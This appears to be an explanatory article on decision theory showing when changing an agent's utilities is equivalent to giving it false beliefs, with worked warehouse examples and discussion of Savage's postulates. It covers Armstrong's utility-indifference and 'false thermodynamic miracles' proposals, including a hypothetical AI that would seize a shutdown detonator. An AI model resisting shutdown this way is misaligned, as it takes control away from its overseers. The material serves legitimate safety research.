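# When changing an agent's goals is equivalent to giving it false beliefs

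## Beliefs, goals and why choices show only their product

In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen, a choice depends only on how likely the agent thinks each possibility is and how much it cares about what it would get in that possibility. The standard theory multiplies the two. Some changes to an agent's goals therefore alter its choices exactly as a false belief would, and an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell whether the goals or the beliefs have changed. This was an obstacle for economists and statisticians trying to measure what people believe. AI safety researchers hoped to use it to make machines act on a falsehood without believing it.

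### States, acts and consequences

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) contains the best-known version of the theory. A *state* is one way the world might be, complete in every respect that matters to the decision. The agent is uncertain which state is the real one and has no control over it. An *event* is a set of states. A *consequence* is an outcome, good or bad, that matters to the agent. An *act* is an option open to the agent, and it yields one consequence in each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that this setup separates belief from desire, because the agent has beliefs about states and desires about consequences.

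Suppose an agent runs a warehouse that may be inspected tomorrow. Call the inspection X. The agent gives X a probability of 0.2, and nothing it does makes X more or less likely. Today it can either prepare for an inspection or ship orders. The two actions and two states (inspection or no inspection) give four consequences, which the agent values as follows.

| | Inspection (X), probability 0.2 | No inspection, probability 0.8 |
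|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 6 | 0 |
| Do not prepare | 0 | 4 |

The numbers in the cells are utilities, and the *utility function* is the rule that assigns them to consequences. For this agent, passing an inspection is worth 6 and a day of undisturbed shipping is worth 4. A failed inspection and a day wasted on preparation are each worth 0.

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities it might yield, with each one weighted by its probability. Write p(s) for the probability of state s, and u(s, a) for the utility of what act a yields in that state. Then

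EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(s, a)

where the sum runs over all the states. Preparing has an expected utility of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2. Not preparing has 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The theory tells the agent to take the act with the highest expected utility, so the agent does not prepare. Human beings often fail to choose this way, and everything below concerns agents that do.

Ut ​ility numbers like 6 and 4 are partly arbitrary. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares utility with temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but choosing a zero and a degree size determines the rest of the scale. With utility, once the zero and unit are chosen, the agent's attitude to gambles determines the other numbers. The warehouse agent, for example, would be indifferent between a quiet day's shipping for certain and a lottery with a two-thirds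 chance of a passed inspection and a one-third chance of a failed one, because two-thirds of 6 is 4.

The best choice depends on how far apart the values of the outcomes are, as well as on their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If staying dry with free hands is worth 10, carrying the umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, by 4.4 to 4.

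### Moving a factor from one side to the other

If we now multiply every utility in the inspection column by 4 and leave the agent's beliefs alone, preparing is worth 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 and not preparing is still worth 3.2, so the agent prepares. It still puts the chance of an inspection at one in five, but it cares four times as much about how things go if one happens.

Now suppose an agent has the original utilities but believes the chance of an inspection is 0.5. For this agent, preparing is worth 3 and not preparing is worth 2, so it also prepares. The two agents make the same choice because 3 and 2 are 4.8 and 3.2 divided by 1.6, and dividing every act's score by the same positive number never changes which score is highest.

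The first of these edits is a *goal change*, which alters the utility function and leaves the probabilities alone. The second is a *belief change*, which does the reverse. The factor by which a goal change multiplies all the utilities in a state is that state's *weight*, k(s). For any positive weights,

p(s) · u(s, a) = [p(s) / k(s)] · [k(s) · u(s, a)]

so an agent whose utilities grow by k(s) and whose probabilities shrink by k(s) has the same products as before. The shrunken probabilities no longer add up to 1. Dividing them all by their total repairs that (this is renormalising), and since it rescales every act's expected utility by the same factor, every choice stays as it was. In the warehouse, an agent that cares four times as much about X but puts its probability at only 1 in 17 behaves just like the original.

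If the goal change comes alone, with nothing on the belief side to cancel it, the agent's choices shift. One can then ask what probabilities an agent with the *original* goals would need in order to choose in the same way. These are the changed agent's *effective belief*:

q(s) = k(s) · p(s) / Σ k(t) · p(t)

where the lower sum runs over all the states t. With only two states it is easier to work in odds. The odds on an inspection start at 1 to 4. A weight of 4 on X makes them 4 to 4, which is a probability of 0.5. A weight of 2 would make them 2 to 4, or one in three, and the agent would still not prepare, because with the original utilities preparing pays only when the probability of X is above 0.4. The weight has to exceed 8/3 before anything visible happens.

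| Agent | Probability of X | Utility of preparing if X occurs | EU of preparing | EU of not preparing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 | 3.2 | Does not prepare |
| Goal change, weight 4 on X | 0.2 | 24 | 4.8 | 3.2 | Prepares |
| Belief change | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Prepares |
| Both, cancelling out | 1/17 | 24 | 1.41 | 3.76 | Does not prepare |

After the goal change the agent has a *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the same consequence is worth more in some states than in others. An extra hundred dollars of sales would count four times as much on an inspection day as on any other. Economists know the problem in this form. Dreze (2015) writes in *Subjective expected utility with state-dependent but action/observation-independent preferences* that when utilities can depend on the state, "only their products matter to decisions", meaning the products of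 the probabilities and the utility scales. Savage's theorem does derive a single set of probabilities from an agent's choices, but it relies on treating each consequence as worth the same in every state.

*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, a blog post, gives a more familiar case with two imaginary donors, April and Autumn. Both used to give to a malaria charity. They thought research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue) had a 0.001% chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The research was therefore worth 100,000 lives in expectation, less than the malaria charity could offer. Then April raised her estimate of the chance to 10%. Autumn kept hers, but moral arguments about the long-term future persuaded her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Both now value the research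 at a billion lives in expectation and donate to it instead.

The equivalence is looser in the donors' case than in the warehouse case. Autumn has raised the value of only one consequence of the research working, not of everything that might happen to her if it works. So if both women are offered a small bet for money, at twenty to one, that the research will succeed, April should take it and Autumn should refuse. For a goal change to mimic a false belief in every choice, it has to apply the weight to everything the agent could get in that state.

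Some people deliberately move the factor from the goals to the probabilities. According to the same post, professional traders often price financial products as if losses were more probable than they are. The traders know the true odds, but putting their dislike of losses into the probabilities makes the mathematics easier.

### Armstrong's proposal

Stuart Armstrong came up with the idea of doing this to an artificial agent as a safety measure. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he imagined an AI system whose motives nobody fully understands, with explosives attached and a person ready to detonate them at the first sign of defection. A clever system would start by taking control of the detonator, but it would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to whether the explosives went off. Armstrong proposed adding compensation to the utility function so that the agent expects equal utility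 whether or not a chosen random event occurs, and then letting that event trigger the explosives.

By March 2015 Armstrong had a second device, "false thermodynamic miracles". According to *Forum digest: corrigibility, utility indifference, and related control ideas* (2015), a summary of posts from an online research forum, the aim was to make an agent act as if it were nearly certain of an event whose real probability is close to zero. The digest lists this device under "Manipulating an agent's beliefs" and utility indifference under a separate heading. It also reports an observation by another researcher, Benja Fallenstein, that indifference could itself be read as a shift in the agent's probabilities.

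Six days after the digest, on 27 March 2015, Armstrong brought the two together in *Utility vs Probability*. The post begins with a designer who wants an AI to behave as if some event X, which the AI cannot affect, were more likely than it is. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utilities to achieve this. He thought the obvious method, giving the AI a false belief, was "dangerous", partly because false beliefs might not be stable.

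Armstrong's derivation compares two acts, α and ω. Write ¬X for the case in which X does not occur. Let g be the utility the agent expects to gain by choosing α over ω if X occurs, and h the gain if it does not (in the warehouse, preparing gains 6 in one case and −4 in the other). The overall expected gain is

g · P(X) + h · P(¬X)

Doubling the odds on X doubles the first term and then divides the whole by 2P(X) + P(¬X), which is the same for every pair of acts. Doubling all the utilities in X also doubles the first term, but without the division. The gain has the same sign either way, so the choice is the same. Halving the utilities in ¬X would work equally well, since it gives the same utility function on a smaller scale. In the warehouse example, leaving the inspection column alone and dividing the other by 4 would make preparing beat not preparing by 1.2 to 0.8.

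Armstrong described the two earlier devices as extreme cases, in which the multiplier is zero. Multiplying the no-inspection column by zero leaves the warehouse agent with nothing at stake on a day without an inspector. It will prepare if there is any chance of a visit, as if it were certain that the inspector was coming, even though it still assigns "no inspection" its true probability of 0.8. *Effective disbelief* means acting as if an event were impossible while still giving it its true probability.

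The zero of a utility scale is a matter of convention. If the agent cannot influence an event, moving the zero before multiplying the utilities by 4 or by 2 does not change the agent's choice. For example, adding 10 to every utility in the warehouse table before applying the weight changes the inspection column from 24 and 0 to 64 and 40. The gap between the acts is still 24, and only the gap affects the choice. The position of the zero matters a great deal if the agent can make X more or less likely, because it then affects how much the agent wants X to happen.

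In a comment on *Utility vs Probability*, a reader extends the argument from two events to any number of possible worlds. For an agent choosing between two acts, the reader multiplies each world's prior probability by the difference in expected utility between the acts in that world. The list of products determines everything the agent will do. The list is 1.2 and −3.2 for the original warehouse agent and 4.8 and −3.2 for the agent with the goal change. For the agent that believes in even odds, it is 3 and −2, which is the second list multiplied by 0.625.

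New evidence multiplies each entry by the probability of that evidence in that world, so two lists that start in proportion stay in proportion. Suppose both agents get a message that is twice as likely on a day without an inspection. The agent that believed the odds were even now puts the chance of an inspection at 1 in 3, below the 0.4 threshold, and stops preparing. The agent with the changed goal lowers its estimate from 1 in 5 to 1 in 9. Preparing is now worth 2.67 to it and not preparing is worth 3.56, so it stops too.

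The exact equivalence weakens Armstrong's reason for making the proposal. Another commenter soon asked how one edit could be dangerous and the other fine if the agent does the same thing in every case.

### From a proposal to a verdict

A safety proposal that rewrites an agent's utility function can leave all its beliefs accurate and still produce the bets, plans and blind spots of an agent that is badly wrong about the world. Someone who can say which false belief the rewrite amounts to can predict many of those failures before anyone builds the system. The work goes in this order:

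1. Establish what Savage had to assume in order to read beliefs off choices.
2. Test whether the goal change is one that a belief change could reproduce, since many are not.
3. Work out the false belief.
4. Predict which bets the changed agent will accept.
5. Predict what it will pay to learn, and what it will prepare for.
6. Check whether it gains by causing the event, or by managing the evidence about it.
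7. Ask what could reveal, from outside, whether someone changed its goals or its beliefs.
8. Decide which of the two to edit.

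## What Savage's theorem assumes in order to read beliefs off choices

Savage started with only an agent's preferences between acts. He proposed seven conditions on those preferences, called postulates, and proved that if the preferences meet all seven, there are probabilities for the events and utilities for the consequences such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. An observer can rescale the utilities or move their zero, as with temperature, but Savage also proved that only one set of probabilities fits.

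The uniqueness result in Savage's theorem seems to let an observer work out what an agent believes from its choices alone, as many statisticians and economists had hoped. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) traces this hope to Bruno de Finetti, who held that the terms on which people would bet on an event reveal how probable they think it is.

Reading beliefs off choices with Savage's theorem requires assuming that each consequence is worth the same in every state, which the postulates do not guarantee. A goal change that makes consequences count for more or less in some states violates this assumption, but the agent's preferences still satisfy every postulate.

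Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, briefly explain what each postulate is for. P1 makes the agent's preferences complete and transitive. P2, the "sure-thing principle", lets the agent compare two acts while ignoring any state in which they yield the same thing. P3 and P4 connect bets to beliefs. P5 rules out an agent that is indifferent to everything, P6 is a continuity condition, and P7 is technical. Savage's proof needs infinitely many states. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, notes that close relatives of the theorem cover finite cases, so the two-state warehouse still works as an example.

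### From bets to beliefs

Suppose an observer offers the warehouse agent a choice of two tickets. One pays $100 if there is an inspection tomorrow. The other pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 balls is red. If the urn holds 30 red balls and the agent takes the urn ticket, it seems to think an inspection has less than a 30% chance. The observer can then change the number of red balls until the agent is indifferent. If an extra $100 is worth the same to the agent on any day, it will be indifferent at 20 red balls, which matches its probability of 0.2. Savage's own construction uses the same idea, but it compares bets on events that can be divided as finely as one likes, instead of using an urn with known odds.

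The inference fails if winning $100 is worth more on some days than on others. P3 and P4 rule out some ways this could happen.

P3 requires that if the agent prefers getting consequence x in every state to getting consequence y in every state, then it also prefers x to y given any event that is not *null*. An event is null if the agent never cares what its acts would yield in that event. Karni and Schmeidler offer the counterexample of a walker in the park who prefers to carry an umbrella if it rains and prefers not to if it is sunny. If "carrying an umbrella" is one of the consequences, the walker's preferences violate P3.

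Under P4, an agent that would rather stake a prize on event E than on event F must still prefer to bet on E if the observer changes the prize or the consolation for losing, as long as the agent still prefers winning to losing. Otherwise the observer could not tell which event the agent thought more likely, because the agent's preference could depend on what was at stake.

An agent can satisfy P3 and violate P4. In Karni and Schmeidler's example, a man buying life insurance always prefers more money to less, but he is more risk-averse about money paid if he dies. To him, x dollars are worth x if he lives and the square root of x if he dies. Event F, in which he lives, has a probability of 1/20, and event G, in which he dies, has a probability of 1/3.

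| Prize | Expected utility of a bet on F | Expected utility of a bet on G | He bets on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 × 1/20 = 5 | 10 × 1/3 = 3.33 | F |
| $25 | 25 × 1/20 = 1.25 | 5 × 1/3 = 1.67 | G |

His beliefs are definite and constant, yet his bets do not rank F and G consistently. He is not irrational, since nobody is obliged to have the same attitude to risk whatever happens to them. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, stresses that P4 is a condition for the measuring technique to work.

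### The weighted agent passes every test

Now give the two tickets to the warehouse agent after the goal change, with its weight of 4 on an inspection. Let $100 be worth 1 to it on an ordinary day and 4 on an inspection day. The inspection ticket has an expected utility of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If a fraction r of the balls are red, the urn ticket has an expected utility of

r × (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.6r

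because the agent might win on either kind of day. The two are equal when r is 0.5, so the agent is indifferent at 50 red balls. The observer concludes that it thinks an inspection is as likely as not, although it still gives an inspection a probability of 0.2.

Checking the postulates would not alert the observer to the problem. The agent prefers more money to less on both kinds of day, as P3 requires. Changing the prize multiplies both sides of every comparison by the same factor, so P4 holds too.

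Savage's postulates are conditions only on preferences. An agent with probabilities p(s) and weights k(s) has exactly the same preferences as an unweighted agent whose probabilities are the effective belief q(s). The unweighted agent is a standard expected-utility maximiser and satisfies every postulate, so the weighted agent does too. Savage's theorem therefore assigns both agents the probabilities q(s).

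The error can also be an overestimate. The earlier agent that cares four times as much about an inspection but gives it a probability of only 1 in 17 is indifferent at 20 red balls, just as the original agent is. Savage's theorem therefore assigns this agent a probability of 0.2 for an inspection, more than three times what it believes.

Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, makes the same argument for Savage's full setting, which has infinitely many states. Savage's probabilities are unique only given what Karni calls the convention that "constant acts are constant-utility acts". A constant act yields the same consequence, such as $100, in every state, and the convention is that it is also equally good in every state. No choices between Savage's acts could show the convention to be wrong, so Karni calls the claim that Savage's probabilities are the agent's beliefs "untestable".

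Requiring an agent to satisfy P3 and P4 is therefore weaker than requiring its utility to be the same in every state. P3 fails when the ranking of consequences changes from one state to another, as it does for the walker with the umbrella. P4 fails when the ranking stays the same but the attitude to risk changes, as it does for the man buying insurance. In both cases the agent's *preferences* vary with the state, which an observer can see in its choices. A weight changes how much a whole state matters but not the preferences within that state.

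In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli shows that if no state is null, any set of probabilities that gives every state a positive chance can fit an agent's choices, provided the utilities are adjusted to match. An observer could therefore assign the same beliefs to every agent that satisfies the postulates, for example that all the states are equally likely, and attribute all the differences in their betting to their goals. The observer can be sure only that an agent gives positive probability to each state that is not null.

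We can infer even less about an agent's beliefs from null states, which are states its choices ignore. Baccelli calls a state "cognitively" null if the agent thinks it is impossible, and "conatively" null if the agent thinks it is possible but doesn't care what happens there. For an agent with effective disbelief, the ignored state is conatively null. If a designer multiplies the no-inspection column by zero, the warehouse agent will prefer the inspection ticket to any urn with even one ball that is not red. Savage's theorem then gives "no inspection" a probability of zero, although the agent gives it 0.8.

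An observer can still learn much about what the agent wants from its choices. Within any state that is not null, a positive weight preserves the order of the consequences, the relative sizes of the gaps between them and the agent's aversion to risk. Baccelli observes that, for most decision theorists, measuring utility involves nothing more than this. But the observer can't tell from the choices how much one state matters compared with another, and would need to know this to separate the probabilities from the weights.

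Before Savage, Frank Ramsey started from an event he called "ethically neutral", meaning that the agent does not care in itself whether it happens. Some of his successors have tried to define such an event by choices alone. They look for an event where the agent is indifferent to swapping the prizes, so that getting x if the event happens and y if it does not is as good as getting y if it happens and x if it does not. They then give the event a probability of one half. The changed warehouse agent is indifferent to every such swap between inspection and no inspection, so this test gives an inspection a probability of one half, though the agent thinks the probability is one fifth and cares a great deal whether an inspection happens. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli concludes that the method works only for someone who has already ruled out utilities that depend on the state.

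### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the difficulty in a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971, which was printed in a 1987 book of essays by the economist Jacques Drèze. Aumann described a man whose gravely ill wife must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. How much the man enjoys his winnings may depend on whether she lives.

In Baccelli's detailed version of the case, Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure. His wife would like his opinion of her chances, and may use it to decide whether to have the operation. She gets a decision theorist to offer him bets on the result. If she survives, x dollars will be worth x to him. Baccelli considers four ways he might react to her death.

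| If his wife dies, Mr Smith would be | Worth of x dollars to him then | What the bets show |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | No consistent order of likelihood: P4 fails |
| Ascetic | −x | An impossible event ranks above her death: P3 fails |
| Devastated | The same whatever x is | Her death appears to be impossible |
| Downhearted | x/2 | Her death appears less likely than he thinks it is |

The cautious husband is the same case as the man buying life insurance. The ascetic would give up worldly things if his wife died, and would then find money a burden. He would rather hold a ticket that can never win than one that pays out if she dies, so his bets suggest that he thinks an impossible event is more likely than her death. In both cases the decision theorist can at least tell that the method has failed.

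The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all of Savage's postulates. Suppose the downhearted husband thinks the operation has an even chance of success. A bet that pays $100 on success is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him. A bet that pays $100 on failure is worth only 0.5 × 50 = 25, because money is worth half as much to him if the operation fails. Savage's method therefore gives success a probability of 2/3. If his wife inferred his beliefs from his bets, she would think the operation safer than he does. The devastated husband's bets would lead his wife to think the operation could not fail.

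Savage answered that the case describes the consequences incompletely. Mr Smith receives either "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", and he can reasonably value these differently. If the description of each consequence includes everything he cares about, each consequence is worth the same to him in every state.

This removes the violations of P3 and P4 but creates another problem. Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every assignment of consequences to states, including all the constant acts. One of these now gives Mr Smith "$50 and the operation has succeeded" in every state, even the states in which his wife dies during surgery. Aumann had made a similar objection in his letter, and Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, quotes Aumann's example of a nonsensical act: "You get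 sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise."

Such acts are common even in very small problems. Schipper considers someone who can own a firm or not own it, where either choice might bring $100 or nothing. A full description of a state specifies what each choice would bring, so there are four states. There are sixteen ways to assign $100 or nothing to the four states, and only four of them are coherent. In the state where both choices bring nothing, for instance, no available choice could produce $100, so "$100 in every state" is not something the person could ever be offered. Every constant act fails for a similar reason. P3 relies on constant acts to say when an agent prefers one consequence to another, so losing them is serious. (The rival theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker does without constant acts, but in general it does not give unique probabilities either.)

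Baccelli also objects that Savage's reply excludes state-dependent utility by definition, including cases that nobody finds puzzling. For example, economists who study insurance routinely assume that money's value to people depends on their health. P3 and P4 are also supposed to be conditions that an agent's preferences might fail to meet, but under the new description hardly any preferences would fail them.

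### Dollars, yen and small worlds

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the problem arises even for an agent with ordinary tastes and no emotional stake in the outcome. Their example uses exchange rates, and two rates are enough to illustrate it. Tomorrow a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen. The agent thinks both rates are equally likely and values a dollar the same at either one. It can choose between two contracts.

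| Contract | Payment in dollars | Equivalent in yen |
|---|---|---|
| Pays only if the rate is 100 | $1 | ¥100 |
| Pays only if the rate is 200 | $1 | ¥200 |

The agent is indifferent between the two bets. An analyst who counts in dollars sees the same prize for each rate and concludes that the agent gives each a probability of 1/2. An analyst who counts in yen sees a prize of ¥100 for the rate of 100 and ¥200 for the rate of 200. If a yen is worth the same at both rates, the agent must think the rate of 100 is twice as likely as the rate of 200, which gives the rate of 100 a probability of 2/3.

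Both analysts can verify that Savage's postulates hold, and each arrives at a probability that is unique given their choice of constant prize. A yen buys twice as much of what this agent wants at the rate of 100 as at the rate of 200. In the terms used for the warehouse, counting in yen therefore puts a weight of 2 on the first rate, and the effective belief in that rate is 2/3. Baccelli writes that the probabilities depend on "the conventional choice of a numéraire", the unit in which one counts.

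The dollar analyst is right about this agent because the agent values dollars. But someone who has seen only its choices can't tell that from them. An agent that values yen and gives the rate of 100 a probability of 2/3 would choose the same contracts at every price.

Savage had noticed the same phenomenon and attributed it to what he called "small worlds". Nobody can list every detail that might affect how a decision turns out, so an analyst works with a simplified model, the small world. A consequence that the model treats as final may still have uncertain effects. Winning ¥200 is a fixed prize in the yen analyst's model, but in a model that also tracks what the money is worth in dollars, it is a gamble on the exchange rate. Savage found that a small world could satisfy all his postulates and still give different probabilities from a more detailed model of the same decision. Schervish,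 Seidenfeld and Kadane showed that this is the same as the currency problem, because the two models treat different things as constant.

Schipper points out that even a model whose states specify the result of every available action is a small world, since it includes only the actions and consequences relevant to the decision at hand. However detailed the model is, the analyst has to decide which prizes are equally good in every state, and Savage's acts provide no test of that decision.

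### Whether there is anything further to find

Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, concludes that a probability derived from choices need not represent what the agent believes, even when the derivation succeeds. The derivation depends on a "tacit convention" about utility, which the agent's beliefs and goals may not fit.

An operationalist thinks that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. On this view, if two combinations of probabilities and utilities lead to the same choices in every case, the question of which is the agent's real one has no content, and one may as well use the simpler. Baccelli reports a similar defence of Savage, that Savage's probabilities are as good as any others because they predict behaviour correctly. Some decision theorists go further and don't separate probability from utility at all. They record only the product of the two for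 each consequence in each state, which is enough to predict much of what economists want to know.

The operationalist is right about predicting bets, since an observer who assigns the changed warehouse agent a probability of 0.5 will never be wrong about which ticket it takes. The operationalist can be wrong when the agent can influence the event, or when new information leads someone to change the agent's incentives. Karni cites work on insurance showing that an insurer who attributes the wrong probabilities to a customer may offer a revised policy that the customer will accept but that no longer gives them the right incentive to take care.

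Mrs Smith, however, wants to know whether the operation is likely to kill her, not how her husband would bet. In a similar case from Baccelli, a foreigner with a stake in an election consults a local expert who believes a certain candidate will win. The expert dreads that result so much that she would not care about any money she received after it. Judging by her bets, the foreigner would conclude that the candidate has no chance. Anyone who wants to use an agent as a source of information needs to know its probabilities separately from its goals, and the operationalist has to say that Mrs Smith and the foreigner are asking for something that does not exist.

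That is hard to maintain about the warehouse agent, because its designer edited the utility function and left the probability of an inspection at 0.2. If the agent honestly reports the chance of an inspection, it will say one in five, and the manager can act on that without sharing the agent's goals. This use counts against an operationalist who insists that the stored number counts as a belief only because it affects choices, and that the weight has the same kind of effect. Robert Nau, a decision theorist whom Baccelli quotes, accepts that true probabilities may be accessible only through "unsubstantiated verbal reports". Other methods infer them from choices that Savage's framework leaves out, such as those of an agent that can affect the event in question.

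## Testing whether a goal change can be rewritten as a belief change

The designer could have edited the warehouse agent's utility function in many ways besides multiplying a column by 4, and most of those edits correspond to no false belief. A simple test using only the old and new utilities shows whether an edit corresponds to a false belief and, if so, which one.

### The test and its proof

Assume that the agent cannot influence which state is real. Assume too that it may face any act, including acts whose result in some state depends on the toss of a coin. Write u(s, x) for what consequence x was worth in state s before the edit and u′(s, x) for what it is worth afterwards. A belief change can reproduce the goal change exactly when, in every state the agent thinks possible,

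u′(s, x) = k(s) · u(s, x) + c(s)

for all the consequences x, where k(s) is never negative and is positive in at least one state. The false belief is then the effective belief from before: multiply each p(s) by k(s) and renormalise.

For each pair of consequences in the same state, the test divides the new gap between their utilities by the old gap. The ratio must be the same for every pair in that state, and it equals the weight k(s). If the old gap was zero, the new gap must also be zero. The constant c(s) doesn't affect the test because it cancels out of every gap.

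It is easy to show that an edit of this form passes. The changed agent's expected utility for an act a is

Σ p(s) · u′(s, a) = Σ p(s) · k(s) · u(s, a) + Σ p(s) · c(s)

The last sum is the same for every act, so it never affects a choice. The sum before it is the positive number Σ p(s) · k(s) times the expected utility of act a for an agent with the original goals and the effective belief.

The converse takes a little longer. Let F(a) be the changed agent's expected utility for an act, and let G(a) be the expected utility for an agent with the original goals and some belief q. Suppose the two agents rank all acts in the same order. Pick two acts that they don't regard as equally good, and stretch and shift G until it agrees with F on both. Given any third act, one of the three lies between the other two in the ranking, and both agents think it exactly as good as the same lottery over those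 two. The expected utility of a lottery is an average, so the adjusted G has to agree with F on the third act too. It follows that F = B · G + A for some constants A and B, with B positive. Now take an act and change what it yields in a single state s, from x to y. F and B · G must change by the same amount:

p(s) · [u′(s, y) − u′(s, x)] = B · q(s) · [u(s, y) − u(s, x)]

Dividing by p(s) shows that every new gap in state s is k(s) = B · q(s) / p(s) times the old one. This factor can't be negative because q(s) is a probability.

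In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) proves much the same result for a different purpose. He fixes an agent's true beliefs and asks which utility functions fit its choices. His running example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must believe he has a 90% chance of recovery. If she actually believes the chance is 10%, a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he stays paralysed, because multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 81 gives odds of 9 to 1.

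### Edits that pass and edits that fail

Each column of the warehouse table has only two consequences, so there is one gap per column to check. A third act makes the test more demanding. Suppose the agent can also half-prepare, which leads to a warning if there is an inspection (worth 3) and half a day's shipping if there isn't (worth 2). The inspection column now contains a pass, a warning and a fail, worth 6, 3 and 0. The table below shows six ways a designer might rewrite that column while leaving the other unchanged.

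| New utilities of pass, warning, fail | New gap ÷ old gap (pass to warning; warning to fail) | Equivalent belief about an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 24, 12, 0 | 4; 4 | Probability 0.5 |
| 56, 53, 50 | 1; 1 | Probability 0.2, as before |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0; 0 | Impossible |
| 0, 3, 6 | −1; −1 | None |
| 6, 0, 3 | 2; −1 | None |
| 24, 18, 0 | 2; 6 | None |

The second edit changes the agent's goals substantially by giving it a bonus of 50 whenever an inspector turns up. The agent now values even a failed inspection far above the best ordinary day, but none of its choices change because it can do nothing to bring an inspector in.

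The third edit is effective disbelief, this time in an inspection. A weight of exactly zero has different effects from a very small one. With a weight of 0.001 on inspections, the agent would still choose a pass over a fail when two acts were otherwise identical, and strong enough evidence of an inspection would make it prepare. With a weight of zero, it is indifferent between passing and failing, and no evidence will make it prepare, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Evidence likewise can't change the mind of a person who is certain that something is impossible.

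In the fourth edit, the agent wants to fail. The formula for the effective belief gives an inspection a probability of −1/3 and no inspection a probability of 4/3, which are not valid probabilities. No belief could produce this preference, because an agent with the original goals prefers passing to failing whatever it thinks the chance of an inspection is. For the same reason, no belief can reproduce the fifth edit, which reorders the column without reversing it.

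The last edit keeps the outcomes in the same order but changes the spacing between their values. A warning used to be as good as a coin toss between a pass and a fail, and now it is better, by 18 to 12. An agent with the original goals is indifferent between the warning and the coin toss in that state, whatever probability it gives the state, so changing that probability cannot reproduce the new preference. In a similar case from Tsakas, a wife values q dollars at q if her husband stays paralysed and at q² if he recovers. Multiplying by a number and adding a constant cannot turn one of those curves into the other.

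An edit can also give the agent a preference it didn't have before. If the original agent doesn't care what colour the shelves are and the new one does, the old gap is zero and the new gap isn't, so the edit fails the test.

Whether a hidden side payment can be rewritten as a belief change depends on how the person values money. In Tsakas's example, the wife values money at the square of the amount and will receive an extra sum c if her husband recovers, so q dollars are then worth (c + q)² to her. The payment changes the relative spacing of her utilities for different amounts, and no belief reproduces that change. If she valued money dollar for dollar, the payment would only add a constant and would not affect her bets. Some economic models instead give people a utility for money of −e^(−q), which makes their aversion to a given gamble the same however rich they are. An extra payment of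 c in one state then multiplies all the utilities in that state by e^(−c). This passes the test, and the person bets exactly as if that state were less likely than she thinks it is.

### Why a short menu lets more through

The proof in one direction relied on the agent facing every possible act, but real agents face only a few. A goal change that fails the test over all possible acts can still be indistinguishable from a false belief when the agent chooses only among the acts available to it.

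Take the edit that made the inspection column 24, 18, 0. If the agent can only prepare or not prepare, a warning never comes up, and the edit looks like a plain weight of 4. Once half-preparing is possible, the difference shows:

| Act | Original goals, probability q of an inspection | After the edit, probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 6q | 4.8 |
| Half-prepare | 3q + 2(1 − q) | 5.2 |
| Do not prepare | 4(1 − q) | 3.2 |

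The edited agent half-prepares. For an agent with the original goals, half-preparing is always worth the average of the other two acts, so it is never strictly the best choice at any value of q. Adding this one option is therefore enough to reveal the edit.

When an agent makes a single choice between two acts, almost any goal change can be rewritten as a belief change. An agent with the original goals prepares if it puts the chance of an inspection above 0.4 and doesn't prepare if it puts the chance below that, so some belief would lead it to make the same choice as the edited agent. This is true even if the edited agent wants to fail inspections, because it doesn't prepare, and neither does the original agent when it puts the chance below 0.4. The exception is when one act is better in every state under the original goals. Beliefs then don't affect the original agent's choice, so a goal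 change that leads to the worse act can't be rewritten as a belief change.

Someone who checks a goal change only against the decisions an agent faces today may find a false belief that fits, then rely on it to predict a decision for which no false belief fits. The full test avoids this problem, but a goal change can fail it because of a choice the agent will never face.

### The same two acts after any evidence

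The comment on *Utility vs Probability* that extended Armstrong's argument to many worlds covers a case between these extremes, where the agent only ever chooses between two acts but may see any evidence first. The question is when a goal change can substitute for a belief change, and vice versa.

Suppose there are n possible worlds and m possible outcomes, and the agent's utility depends only on the outcome. Let M be a grid with a row for each world and a column for each outcome. Each entry is the probability of that outcome in that world if the agent takes the first act, minus its probability if the agent takes the second. If the first act is preparing and the second is not preparing, M is as follows.

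| | Passed inspection | Failed inspection | Wasted day | Full day's shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| No inspection | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

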